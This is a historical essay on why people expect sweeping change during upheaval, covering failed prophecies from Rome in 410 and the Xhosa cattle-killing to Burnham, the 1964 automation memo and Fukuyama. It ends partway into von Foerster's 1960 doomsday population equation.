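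Evidence on individuals' attitudes links the appeal of large explanations more to the state of the community than to personal grievance. *Meta-Analysis of Psychological, Cognitive and Personality Correlates*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found that conspiracy belief has only a small association with relative deprivation and a moderate one with anomie, the sense that shared rules no longer hold. Conspiracy belief is a rough stand-in for millenarian belief, however.

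The American political scientist Michael Barkun put disaster in the place of deprivation. In *Disaster and the Millennium* (1974) he argued that people normally depend on familiar surroundings to tell them what is true and whom to trust. When those surroundings disappear, they become open to ideas they would once have laughed at. He thought that disaster was necessary for a millenarian movement but not sufficient, and he named four further conditions:

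- There must be several disasters, because a community can usually recover from one.
- Ideas about a coming perfect age must already be in circulation.
- A charismatic leader must use those ideas to explain what has happened.
- The stricken area must be fairly uniform and cut off from outside.

The last condition explains why he expected such movements mainly in the countryside. A flood or fire in a big city rarely destroys everything, and helpers soon arrive from districts where life continues as usual. A village that loses its harvest, its elders and its land has no intact part of society left to set an example. Thornton's finding that recent losses mattered more than the long decline since European contact fits this account fairly well.

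Barkun's theory is more useful than Aberle's because evidence could disprove it. It rules out a millenarian movement in a prosperous suburb untouched by disaster. Yet in 1954 a housewife in Oak Park, outside Chicago, gathered followers who expected a flood to destroy much of North America within weeks. Her group was tiny, so one could reply that only sizable movements need a disaster. That reply is reasonable, but it turns a theory about where such movements come from into one about how far they spread. Barkun's conditions also share a weakness with Sorokin's list, because a fair test would have to include isolated, disaster-stricken villages where no prophet appeared.

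### Wallace's stages

Anthony Wallace described a revitalization movement as a sequence of stages. The stages are easy to see in the case he knew best, that of the Seneca, an Iroquois people in what is now New York and Pennsylvania.

1. In the steady state, customary ways of dealing with hardship work for nearly everyone.
2. In the period of increased individual stress, they begin to fail. American soldiers burned many Seneca towns in 1779, and by 1797 the Seneca had given up most of their land.
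3. In the period of cultural distortion, people cope in ways that make matters worse. Drinking, violence and accusations of witchcraft spread, and obligations between relatives lapse.
4. In the period of revitalisation, someone works out a new way to live and others adopt it. In 1799 Handsome Lake, a Seneca man who had been drinking heavily and was close to death, had a series of visions.
5. In the new steady state, the new way of life has become ordinary.

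Wallace divided the fourth stage into tasks. The prophet first reorganises his "mazeway", Wallace's term for a person's mental picture of himself, his society and the world, and of how to act in it. This often happens suddenly, in a dream or vision. He then preaches, and a small circle of disciples organises the converts. The movement meets opposition and adapts by changing its doctrine, negotiating or fighting. If enough people join, daily life changes, and the movement settles into an institution that preserves the new customs.

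Handsome Lake's early teaching included a prediction that the world would be destroyed. Later he put more weight on giving up alcohol, keeping families together and having men farm with ploughs, where women had farmed with hoes. The prediction was wrong, but his preaching helped to bring about a lasting change in the way many Seneca lived, and people still practise his religion.

The sequence implies that prophets should succeed long after a crisis begins, when the older remedies have visibly failed, and hardly at all in its first weeks. Gray's essay appeared nine days into a lockdown, far too early to fit. But an essayist isn't a prophet with a following, and Wallace was explaining movements, so his theory may have little bearing on magazine articles.

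He also thought that a movement's success depends on how realistic its doctrine is and how much force its opponents use. The claim is plausible, though it is hard to judge a doctrine's realism without knowing how it turned out. The evidence also leaves out communities that never got beyond the third stage and movements that died out before anyone wrote about them. The stages may therefore be a poor guide to what a distressed community will do next, even if they describe successful movements accurately.

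### Stories of certain victory

Leaders have a reason to tell followers that history is on their side. Suppose that joining an uprising leaves each person 10 units worse off, win or lose, and that victory brings each participant 50 units that bystanders don't get. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of victory is above 20%. If everyone puts it at 10%, everyone stays at home. If a convincing story raises their estimate to 30%, they join, and their numbers raise the real chance of victory. The forecast can have this effect whatever evidence its author had. It also makes sacrifice easier to justify, since almost any loss looks small beside a permanent victory for all future generations.

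But a promise of certain victory can also discourage people from taking part, since they have little reason to take the risk if victory is inevitable and everyone will share the benefits. The German jurist Rudolf Stammler raised this objection to Marxists, and the Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov answered it in 1898. Plekhanov agreed that nobody would found a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon, because human action plays no part in eclipses. But he argued that it does play a part in revolutions, so a revolution can be inevitable only because people will choose to work for it. He added that believers in predestination, such as the English Puritans, had been remarkably energetic.

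The German socialists of the same period seemed a rather awkward test of Plekhanov's answer. Their leading theorist, Karl Kautsky, wrote in 1893 that theirs was a revolutionary party but not one that makes revolutions. The party grew enormously but mostly waited. In 1940 the critic Walter Benjamin wrote that nothing had corrupted the workers as much as the belief that they were swimming with the current. That belief helped the party recruit, but it may also have discouraged members from acting.

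A story's usefulness to a movement helps explain why the movement keeps or spreads it, but is a weaker explanation of why anyone thought of it. If usefulness is the reason, grand narratives should be common wherever leaders need volunteers, even in calm times, and leaders should describe victory as close as well as certain. The evidence for this is mainly examples. Movements that promised victory and attracted nobody have left few records, so historians mostly see the cases in which the promise seems to have worked.

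### When the promised date passes

If a story survives because it holds a group together, its followers might keep it even after events refute it. The most famous evidence for this concerns Dorothy Martin's group in Oak Park. Martin believed that extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would send flying saucers to collect her followers. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

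*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) predicted that committed believers would try harder to win converts after a prophecy failed, provided five conditions were met. The belief must be deeply held and must affect how people act. The believers must have taken steps that are hard to undo, such as giving up a job. The belief must be one that events can refute. Events must then refute it in a way the believers recognise. Each believer must also have the support of others. Leon Festinger, who co-wrote the book, called the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs cognitive dissonance, and thought that new converts relieve it by making the old belief seem more credible.

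According to the book, early on 21 December, after several saucers had failed to arrive, Martin wrote down a new message that God had cancelled the flood because the group had spread so much light. The book also reports that believers who had turned away most reporters now telephoned the newspapers themselves. Many people have since learned from this story that true believers respond to failure by becoming more committed.

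Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan opened in early 2025, according to Bunk, an American history website. Kelly (2025) used them in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

The theory requires recruiting to rise after the failure, but Kelly shows there had been plenty before. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's chief supporter, wrote to editors about the prophecy in August. The book says that apparently none of them printed the letter, but *Roundhouse* magazine did in September and published a sequel in October. Riecken's own notes from 18 December mention "a great deal of proselytizing". The book also treats similar visits differently. Early in December, a salesman of cemetery plots heard the prophecy explained for over an hour, which the book counts as part of a period of little recruiting. It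 presents an air force sergeant's visit on 18 December, when he heard the prophecy explained for an hour and a half, as a sign of new zeal.

The researchers also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was the favourite son of God. On the night of the failure, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed and explained passionately why he himself could not afford to doubt. Riecken then went back in and announced that his own doubts were gone. Festinger's notes record that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began to write, producing the message that saved the prophecy. Another observer faked messages from extraterrestrials to impress a member of the group.

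Festinger's accounts don't agree with each other either. In the 1956 book, only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, were heavily committed, and 18 could hardly count as members. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely".

Kelly is less convincing about how quickly the belief died. In a 1955 magazine article, Martin said she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly reads these remarks as retreats, but they could equally be reinterpretations of the kind Festinger's theory predicts. Kelly also quotes an observer's report in which Martin insisted after Christmas that extraterrestrials had been hiding in the crowd on Christmas Eve. He rightly notes that the 24 volumes of her later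 teachings never defend the prophecy, but that omission is better evidence of what she wished to remember than of what she believed in January 1955.

The evidence for deliberate deception is also stronger on some points than on others. The authors' notes show that they knew about the earlier recruiting, which is hard to excuse. According to Kelly's summary, Riecken "later admitted" to having precipitated the climax of the study. In the notes from that night, Riecken says he precipitated "quite a scene" inside the house. He admits that he interfered, but not that he caused the message.

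The general claim doesn't depend on Martin's group alone, and other studies support Kelly on it. Researchers who watched a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s found no burst of recruiting after its prophecy failed. Another team reported in 1983 that failed prophecy had reduced a Baha'i sect's numbers, conviction and enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed dates, but they still have millions of members, so a failed prophecy doesn't always destroy a group.

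Two influential reviews, by Gordon Melton in 1985 and Lorne Dawson in 1999, had concluded that religious groups usually survive failed prophecy. Kelly reexamined Melton's five examples of survival. Two of the groups had collapsed immediately, one had lost many members, and the fate of a fourth was unknown. Groups that still meet are easier to study, so the known cases will include too many survivors.

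Martin and the Laugheads eventually gave up the flood prediction but kept believing in the extraterrestrials. Later, in Latin America, they studied messages they believed came from space, and Martin gained new followers under the name Sister Thedra. This may be the more common outcome. People drop a dated forecast when it fails but keep the wider beliefs that produced it, and those beliefs can lead to another forecast. That helps explain why so many failed dates have done so little to discourage new ones.

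### Upheaval as a reason to expect change

People may also expect great change during upheaval because they treat upheaval as evidence of it, which none of the explanations so far assumes. If great changes in how people live tend to come with wars, epidemics and revolutions, it is sensible to take the prospect of such change more seriously during one. Someone who does so isn't necessarily compensating for a loss of control, any more than someone who expects rain after hearing thunder.

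Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 2% of decades bring a transition, 20% bring upheaval, and 80% of transitions come in decades of upheaval. In 1,000 decades:

| | Transition | No transition | All decades | Chance of a transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheaval | 16 | 184 | 200 | 8% |
| Calm | 4 | 796 | 800 | 0.5% |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

A decade of upheaval has an 8% chance of bringing a transition, four times the usual chance and sixteen times the chance in a calm decade. Yet a writer who announced a new age in every decade of upheaval would be wrong 92% of the time. One should therefore expect a long run of failed announcements even if upheaval is strong evidence of change.

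The writer would also have predicted 16 of the 20 transitions that occurred. A sceptic who always predicted no transition would be right 98% of the time but would miss all 20. Which of them did better depends on what the forecasts are for. Many people insure their houses against fires far less likely than 8%, and this is considered sensible even when no fire occurs. The writer's mistake was to say that a transition was coming, when the evidence showed only that one was four times as likely as usual.

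The arithmetic follows a simple rule:

chance of a transition in upheaval = usual chance × (share of transitions that come with upheaval ÷ share of all decades that have upheaval)

The more freely people use the word "upheaval", the less reason an upheaval gives them to expect a new age. If historians find one in half of all decades, and 80% of transitions still fall in those decades, the chance of a transition in such a decade drops from 8% to 3.2%. If they find one in 80% of decades, the chance is back to 2%, and knowing that a decade has an upheaval doesn't change the estimate.

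We can tell this explanation apart from the psychological ones by looking at what people come to believe. A frightened sailor in a storm might touch a lucky coin or expect the mast to break, but only the expectation is about what storms do. If upheaval works as evidence, forecasts should concern things that the upheaval makes more likely, and should grow bolder as the damage to institutions gets worse. Burke's warning about the French army meets that standard, but right-foot-first rituals in a sealed room and Martin's flood do not.

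It would be hard to replace the invented numbers with real ones. There is no agreed list of transitions, and some, like the adoption of farming, took many centuries, so it isn't obvious which decade to put them in. The estimate could also be circular, because rapid technical change is both a form of upheaval and part of industrialisation. If a historian counts the steam engine as an upheaval and the factories it powered as the transition, the two will go together by definition. A fair estimate would have to identify upheavals only from evidence people had at the time.

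## Six sweeping forecasts and what followed them

The six forecasts below were chosen for contrast, not as a sample. All of them are famous, so they have passed through the same filter as Sorokin's list, and the number that came true can't show how often sweeping forecasts do. Comparing them is still useful if we ask the same questions about each: what had just happened, what people forecast, what followed, and which part of the forecast came true.

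### Rome after 410

Goths under their king Alaric entered Rome on 24 August 410 and looted it for three days. No foreign army had taken the city for eight centuries. The scholar Jerome, who was in Bethlehem working on a commentary on the prophet Ezekiel, wrote that the whole world had perished in one city. Many pagans blamed the ban on sacrifices to the old gods, which Christian emperors had imposed about twenty years before.

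The sack of Rome in 410 led one writer to lament the end of the world, but another was confident that the city would survive. Rutilius Namatianus, a former prefect of Rome, wrote a poem about his voyage home to Gaul in 417 in which he promised that the city would last as long as the earth, and that disasters only made it stronger.

Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in North Africa, avoided both in *The City of God*. He argued that no empire's fortunes reveal where history is going, because what matters is the fate of a community of believers that no state contains. He wrote that the Roman empire was afflicted rather than changed, that it had recovered from such troubles before, and that nobody need despair of another recovery, but he asked who could know God's will. He also mocked Christians who calculated the date of the end, and cited a pagan oracle's failed prediction that Christianity would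 last 365 years. By Augustine's count the time ran out in about 398, and the next year imperial officials tore down the temples in Carthage.

Orosius, a young priest from Spain, wrote a history at Augustine's request to show that earlier times had been worse. He searched pagan histories for wars, famines, plagues and earthquakes, and found many. He said the Goths had been mild by comparison, since Alaric had spared people who took refuge in the main churches.

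This is an early version of the sceptic's reply, and its comparison is unfair. Orosius dated the sack to the city's 1,164th year and was writing about seven years after it. If a disaster as bad as the sack always had a 1% chance of happening in any year, there would be about a 7% chance of at least one in seven years, and at least one in 1,164 years would be practically certain. The longer period will nearly always contain the worst event, even when the danger is constant. And if earlier times were worse, that still doesn't show that the present trouble will pass.

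The crisis didn't pass. The Vandals, another Germanic people, crossed to Africa in 429 and were besieging Hippo when Augustine died there in 430. They took Carthage in 439, depriving the Western Empire of its richest provinces, and sacked Rome in 455. The last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476. Jerome was right about where the Western Empire was heading, though about two generations early. He was badly wrong about the whole world, since the Eastern Empire lasted until 1453. Orosius may have been right that earlier Romans had suffered more, but a reader who took comfort from this in 417 would have misjudged the rest of the century.

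### Condorcet in hiding

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician, supported the French Revolution but later attacked the constitution of 1793, and the ruling faction ordered his arrest. While hiding in a Paris lodging house, he wrote *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (translated by Keith Michael Baker, 2004). He died in a prison cell in 1794, and nobody knows whether the cause was suicide, illness or murder. The book was published the following year.

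He hoped that inequality between nations would disappear, that people within each nation would become more equal, and that human beings themselves would improve. He argued that since sensible people judge the future by past experience, a philosopher may predict humanity's future in the same way, provided that he claims no more certainty than the number and consistency of his observations can support.

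Baker warns that "perfectibility" sounds more absolute in modern English than it did in Condorcet's French. Condorcet wrote that improvement had no limit anyone could specify, but he also said that people would not become immortal. He thought the length of life might keep rising while always staying below some ceiling, or might eventually pass any given number, and he didn't claim to know which.

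Much of what he expected has happened. Historians estimate that global life expectancy was about 30 years in 1800, and it is now about 73. Roughly one adult in eight could read in 1820, compared with nearly nine in ten today. He wanted public insurance for old people and widows, which most rich countries now have. He expected slavery to end, and no country has permitted it by law since Mauritania abolished it in 1981. He also argued for equal rights for women, which very few politicians of his time supported and most countries now recognise, at least in law.

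The changes were slow and sometimes went backwards. France abolished slavery in its colonies while Condorcet was in hiding, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. French women first voted in 1945. The income gap between rich and poor nations, which he expected to close, widened for most of the next two centuries. He also thought people would come to regard war as a crime on a level with assassination, but within a few years Napoleon's armies were marching across Europe. Whether human lifespan has a limit is still an open question. The longest life on record ended in 1997 at 122 years, and nobody has matched it since.

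Condorcet also asked whether a growing and happier population would outgrow its food supply. He thought the danger was distant and that people would by then choose to have fewer children. Thomas Malthus wrote his 1798 essay on population partly to refute this. On this point, Condorcet's forecast has held up better than Malthus's. Since 1798 the world's population has grown about eightfold, people eat better, and the average woman has between two and three children.

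Condorcet gave almost no dates, which makes his record look better than it should, because an improvement with no deadline can always be said to be still on its way. His hopeful theory of history also predated the Terror. His friend Turgot, later a minister of Louis XVI, had lectured on the progress of the human mind at the Sorbonne in 1750, in much calmer times. Condorcet kept the theory through the upheaval, even though he had good reason to drop it.

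### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse said she had met two men at a river who identified themselves by the names of people long dead. She lived among the Xhosa, whose lands lay east of the British Cape Colony in what is now South Africa. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) translates the fullest account of the men's message. They said that the living cattle were polluted by witchcraft, and that people must slaughter them all, stop planting, and build new grain pits, houses and cattle-folds. Then the whole nation would rise from the dead.

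The Xhosa had just lost the war of 1850 to 1853 against Britain, whose troops burned their crops and took their cattle. Then bulls shipped from Europe brought lungsickness, an incurable cattle disease that killed perhaps 100,000 animals. One chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. A false rumour also spread that Russia had beaten the British in the Crimea. At least five prophets before Nongqawuse had announced that the Russians were black, were Xhosa warriors returned from the dead, and were on their way. Britain was on the winning side, and the peace treaty was already a few weeks old when Nongqawuse began to prophesy.

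Over thirteen months, by Peires's estimate, about 85% of Xhosa men killed their cattle and destroyed their corn. Some 400,000 cattle died, about 40,000 people starved, and at least as many again left home in search of food. The colonial government gave most of the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and to its African allies. (The number of deaths comes from a newspaper and a bishop, so it is rough, although Peires reached a similar figure independently.)

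*'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) describes how the movement survived repeated failed dates. Nongqawuse first promised the resurrection for August 1856. Further disappointments followed in November, January and February, and the movement died out after a last one in May 1857. Each time, she could blame the minority who had kept their cattle, because the new herds were supposed to rise only when all the old ones were dead, so each failure became a reason to kill more. A man who had already slaughtered his herd also had little left to lose by waiting another month. The slaughter fits Festinger's condition about steps that are hard to undo much better than anything in Dorothy Martin's living room did, although the Xhosa believers put pressure on their neighbours instead of seeking new converts.

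Peires, unlike Sorokin, also looked at the people who refused. He lists eleven chiefs individually and the chiefs of the neighbouring Mfengu people as a single entry. All five chiefs who believed strongly had lost many cattle to lungsickness, but four of the nine entries with heavy losses were strong unbelievers. The loss of land explains even less. Of the five chiefs who had lost the most land, two believed strongly, two wavered and one refused outright. Peires concludes that lungsickness was necessary for the movement but not sufficient. One chief, Feni, opposed the killing for almost a year, even through the great disappointment of February 1857, then began to slaughter his cattle in April when the disease reached his herd.

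That detail suggests a practical motive alongside faith. Meat from infected cattle was inedible, and it was illegal to sell the hides of animals that had died of the disease, so an owner who expected to lose his herd gave up less by killing it early. This doesn't explain the destruction of healthy corn.

People have long disagreed about what the episode means. Bradford and Qotole recount in *A great debate* that colonial writers called it a "delusion" aimed at war, and that the Xhosa writer W. W. Gqoba attacked this war-plot theory in 1888. Peires reports that most Xhosa today blame a plot by the British governor, Sir George Grey. Peires relies heavily on Gqoba, whose account was published more than thirty years after the events.

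Nothing that Nongqawuse foretold came true, but nearly eighty years of Xhosa resistance to the colony collapsed within months. Anyone who checked only whether a great change had followed the prophecy would wrongly count it as a success. Huntington thought that forecasts of American decline could prevent the decline. In this case, believers acted on a forecast of deliverance and brought about their own ruin, though disease and war had already made them desperate.

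### Burnham and the winning side

James Burnham taught philosophy at New York University and had recently broken with the Trotskyists, a dissident communist movement, when he wrote *The Managerial Revolution* in 1940. Germany had just conquered most of Western Europe and had a pact with the Soviet Union. The United States was only beginning to recover from a ten-year depression. Burnham concluded that capitalism was disappearing and that socialism was not replacing it. He predicted that a new class of managers (executives, technicians, officials and soldiers) would take power and abolish private ownership. Three super-states centred on Germany, Japan and the United States would divide the world.

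Six years later George Orwell, in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, set Burnham's predictions beside the dates on which he had made them:

| Burnham wrote | What was happening | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Germany had beaten France | Germany would win, and would attack Russia only after defeating Britain | Germany invaded Russia in June 1941 and lost the war |
| Late 1941 | German troops were near Moscow | Russia would split in two | Russia held together |
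| Early 1944 | Russia and Japan had signed a treaty | Russia would help save Japan from total defeat | Russia attacked Japan in August 1945 |
| Winter 1944–45 | Russian troops were advancing quickly | Russia would conquer all of Eurasia | The advance ended in central Europe |

Orwell wrote that "at each point Burnham is predicting a continuation of the thing that is happening". He blamed this on power worship, which makes whoever is winning look invincible. He thought it also makes people expect change to be faster and more complete than it is, because they forget how much of one epoch survives into the next. Such a thinker may get the direction of events right but "will miscalculate their tempo".

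Orwell's essay is brilliant, but the case isn't quite as neat as he makes it. Burnham's book predicted that Russia would break apart, and he wrote it while Germany and Russia were at peace, so that forecast didn't simply extend the latest news. Orwell also claims that a poll in 1940 would have found intelligent people more likely to expect a German victory, but the poll was hypothetical.

The historian of socialism George Lichtheim wrote in *Ideas of the Future* (1966) that anyone who discusses the probable future has to project from tendencies visible in the present, so extrapolation can't be a mistake in itself. Even someone who expects a trend to break usually points to another trend that will break it. Whether an extrapolation is sound depends on how long the trend has run and what keeps it going. Germany's run of victories was less than a year old when France fell, and it depended on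 opponents Germany could reach by land. The role of salaried managers in large companies had been growing for decades, and its growth didn't depend on any one war.

The longer trend did continue. Managers who own little of the business run most big companies today, and in the rich countries government spending rose from about a quarter of national output in the late 1930s to more than two-fifths by 1980. Private property comfortably survived both changes. Orwell said that the failed predictions did not disprove the general theory. In October 1945 he had written that Burnham's map of a world divided between super-states had turned out to be correct, even though Burnham had named the wrong ones.

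Orwell's own forecasts had mixed results. During the war he declared that Britain must choose between socialism and defeat, and in 1946 he still called capitalism "now obviously doomed", though by then he had listed several of his wartime errors in print. He also observed that every prediction of a Russian return to capitalism had failed, and that such a return looked less likely than ever. This was the same reasoning he criticised in Burnham, and Russia began selling off its state industries in 1992. He was right that the Soviet regime would have to become democratic or perish, but he set no date, and the regime lasted another 45 years.

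### The Triple Revolution and the fear of machines

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American writers, scientists and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum announcing three simultaneous revolutions, in automation, weapons and civil rights. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal. A magazine article of the time, reproduced by CESJ (2012), an American economic-reform group, called them "far-out thinkers".

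They were mainly concerned with "cybernation", the combination of computers with machines that regulate themselves. They argued that it would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. Since most people could buy goods only with wages, those who lost their jobs would be poor even though goods were plentiful. They called the industrial system "no longer viable" and said the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

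The United States had been through two recessions since 1957. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the 1960s, and was about 30% among black teenagers. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year for three years, well above the usual rate. The committee calculated that of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had produced only about 200,000 through its own efforts. The committee said that if automation then spread to services, "no significant job creation will take place in the private sector in coming years".

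Instead, private employers added more than nine million jobs over the next five years. Unemployment fell to 3.8% in 1966 and 3.5% in 1969. Congress had set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, but much of the problem had gone by the time the commission published *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). The commission blamed the earlier unemployment on an economy that had grown too slowly to absorb both rising productivity and a growing workforce. It still recommended a minimum family income, as the committee had.

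The committee's arithmetic was good. It estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year just to stop unemployment rising, and by another $40–60 billion in all to bring it down to an acceptable level. Output grew by about $47 billion in 1964, $58 billion in 1965 and $71 billion in 1966, part of which was inflation, and unemployment fell much as those estimates implied. The committee was wrong to believe that demand could not grow so fast. A large tax cut had become law less than a month before the letter, and spending on the Vietnam War followed. The war alone does not explain the recovery, though the committee's defenders could claim it does, because the committee had warned that military budgets were propping up employment. Unemployment was well below 5% by the autumn of 1965, before most of the war money had been spent, and it has fallen below 4% since then with a far smaller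 share of output going to defence.

The committee also chose misleading years. The period from 1957 to 1962 starts at the peak of a boom and ends in a half-finished recovery, which would make job creation look weak with or without computers. The committee also relied on three years of fast productivity growth to predict that the pace would rise further, but it fell sharply after 1973.

Part of the forecast came true, but slowly and for a smaller group than predicted. The committee said that discouraged people were leaving the workforce for good. In the mid-1960s, about 97% of American men between 25 and 54 had a job or were looking for one. The share is now about 89%, and economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to machines. Over the same period, tens of millions of women took paid work, which is hard to reconcile with a general disappearance of jobs.

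Such fears were already old in 1964. In 2015 the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth reviewed two centuries of them in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. English textile workers smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816. The economist David Ricardo had thought machines good for everyone, but in 1821 he argued that they could harm workers. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", but he expected it to be temporary and predicted a fifteen-hour week within a century. He was about right on how much richer people would become. Working hours have fallen too, though most full-time employees still work more than twice the hours he predicted.

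A simple example shows why these forecasts have usually failed. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 shirts a week, and a new machine lets each worker make twice as many. If shirts become so cheap that sales rise to 2,500, the trade needs 125 workers. If sales rise only to 1,200, it needs 60, and the other 40 depend for work on whatever customers buy with the money they save on shirts. Often that is something nobody made before, so the new jobs are harder to predict than the lost ones.

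Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth acknowledge that this process is painful. The 40 may be too old to retrain or live too far from the new jobs, and during the Industrial Revolution average wages lagged well behind output for decades. A weaver in 1815 was right to fear for his livelihood, even though predictions of permanent mass unemployment proved wrong.

The long run of false alarms is good evidence against the idea that any impressive new machine will destroy work in general, but weaker evidence about a machine that could also do whatever new jobs appear. Two members of the Ad Hoc Committee, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, added a note predicting that machines would fill the new openings too. Horses are the standard example. Railways increased demand for them in the nineteenth century, because goods still had to travel to and from the station. A stable owner in 1900 could have pointed to decades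 of groundless worry about steam. Engines that could do the remaining work then arrived, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to roughly 3 million by 1960.

### What Fukuyama claimed

In February 1989, with the Berlin Wall still standing, Francis Fukuyama gave a lecture in Chicago that he published that summer as an essay, *The End of History?*. The paper version of the lecture, *Have We Reached the End of History?* (Fukuyama, 1989), responds to four years of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union and ten years of market reform in China. By the end of July, when the *Washington Post* ran an adaptation of the essay, people were arguing about it in New York, London and Sydney. Education Week (1989) reported that he had predicted "something truly mind-boggling: the end of history". Popular accounts dropped his question mark and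 took "history" to mean events. More than two decades later, a Bloomberg article carried by the Kyiv Post still opened with "History isn't over, after all".

Fukuyama used "history" in a narrower sense, taken from the German philosopher Hegel, for whom it was a contest between ideas about how to organise society. Hegel thought the contest had been settled in 1806, when Napoleon beat Prussia at Jena and the principles of the French Revolution seemed to have won. The philosopher Alexandre Kojève defended this view in Paris in the 1930s. Fukuyama argued that fascism had been defeated in 1945, that nobody in Moscow or Beijing really believed in communism any longer, and that no other ideology with worldwide appeal was left to compete with liberal democracy.

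He denied several claims that people still attribute to him. He expected ethnic and nationalist violence to continue and perhaps increase, and terrorism and wars of national liberation to remain important. He didn't think Russia or China would become liberal in the foreseeable future, and he warned that Russian ultranationalists believed passionately in their cause. A Russian war of conquest is therefore weaker evidence against his forecast than his critics suppose.

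Some of what he did say has aged badly. He wrote that Chinese competitiveness and expansionism had virtually disappeared from the world scene, and that the new China resembled Gaullist France far more than Germany before 1914. He described Beijing's crackdowns on dissent as tactical adjustments in a difficult transition. In June 1989, after his lecture but before the worldwide argument over it, the Chinese army killed at least hundreds of protesters around Tiananmen Square, and the Communist Party is still in power. He also thought that large-scale war between big states was disappearing and that conquest had lost all legitimacy. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts against at least the claim about conquest.

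Events in Eastern Europe moved faster than he expected. In February 1989 he reasonably thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to become a democracy soon, but he did not suggest that it might cease to exist within three years. Burnham, by contrast, always expected the old order to fall sooner than it did.

His central claim is hard to test because it concerns ideas. If a country becomes liberal, that confirms the theory, and if it doesn't, he can call its liberalism "incomplete". Only a new ideology with universal ambitions would clearly count against him, and he admitted that he couldn't rule one out. This part of his claim has held up well, since communism has not recovered its old appeal and few people outside China or the Muslim world want to copy the Chinese party or an Islamic state. But liberal government has not kept spreading. Democracies multiplied in the 1990s, but in 2024 the V-Dem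 Institute, a Swedish research group, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in about two decades that autocracies had outnumbered democracies.

Fukuyama has revised the theory several times. He no longer expects smooth progress towards liberal democracy, but he has never named a better system. His 1992 book put more weight on the human desire for recognition, and on the danger that comfortable people with nothing left to fight for would start fighting anyway, a worry that also closes the 1989 essay. In 1999 he wrote that history could not end while science continued, because biotechnology might change human nature. By 2014 he was writing at length about political decay, especially in the United States. In 2017 he told the *Washington Post* that 25 years earlier he had no theory of how democracies could go backwards, and that they clearly could. Yet in 2022, with Russia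 struggling in Ukraine and China locked down against Covid-19, he argued in *The Atlantic* that the weakness of strongman rule supported his original thesis. After Donald Trump's second election victory in 2024, he wrote that American voters had decisively rejected liberalism.

### Direction, speed and completeness

A forecast that one age is ending and another beginning makes at least three claims. Things will move a certain way, they will do so soon, and the change will be total. The six cases score very differently on them:

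| Forecast | Direction | Speed | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerome: Rome's fall is the end of the world | Right for the Western Empire | Two generations early | Wrong; the East survived |
| Condorcet: improvement without limit | Mostly right | No date given | Partial; war and gaps between nations remain |
| Nongqawuse: the dead will rise | Wrong | Every date failed | Wrong |
| Burnham: managers will replace capitalists | Right on managers, wrong on the war | Too fast | Wrong; private ownership survived |
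| Ad Hoc Committee: machines will end the job system | Right for some workers | Too fast | Wrong; total employment grew |
| Fukuyama: no rival to liberal democracy is left | Right on communism, mixed on democracy | Too slow on the Soviet collapse | Incomplete, and recently in retreat |

The six forecasts were most accurate about the direction of change. Famous forecasts probably make this accuracy look better than it is, because people have little reason to reread one that got everything wrong unless it also led to thousands of deaths. The forecasts were least accurate about how complete the change would be. Even the collapse of the Western Empire left Roman law, the Latin language and the Church in place, which is consistent with Orwell's remark about epochs.

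A forecast that makes all three claims is much less likely to be right than any one of them, because each can fail separately. Suppose a writer has a 70% chance of getting the direction right, a 40% chance of then getting the speed right, and, if both are right, a 30% chance that the change is as complete as he says. The chance that the whole forecast is correct is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 8%. A sceptic who bets against the whole forecast will usually win, but if he also dismisses its direction, he will be wrong about that 70% of the time.

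## The population equation whose end date was 13 November 2026

None of those six forecasts gave a figure for each year, so people could argue about them for decades. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) supplied an equation that gives a population for every year, so anyone can check when it stopped working. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, published the article in *Science* with two of his students. Its full title includes the date Friday, 13 November 2026, when, according to the subtitle, the human population would "approach infinity" if it grew as it had for the previous two millennia.

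### How the equation reaches infinity

Ordinary population growth follows the rule

dN/dt = aN

Here *N* is the number of people, *dN/dt* is the number added each year, and *a* is the growth rate, which is births minus deaths as a share of the population. If *a* stays at 2%, a town of 1,000 gains 20 people in its first year and doubles about every 35 years. Biologists often assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and the population then levels off. Fruit fly populations in milk bottles level off in roughly this way. Under either assumption, the population remains finite at every date.

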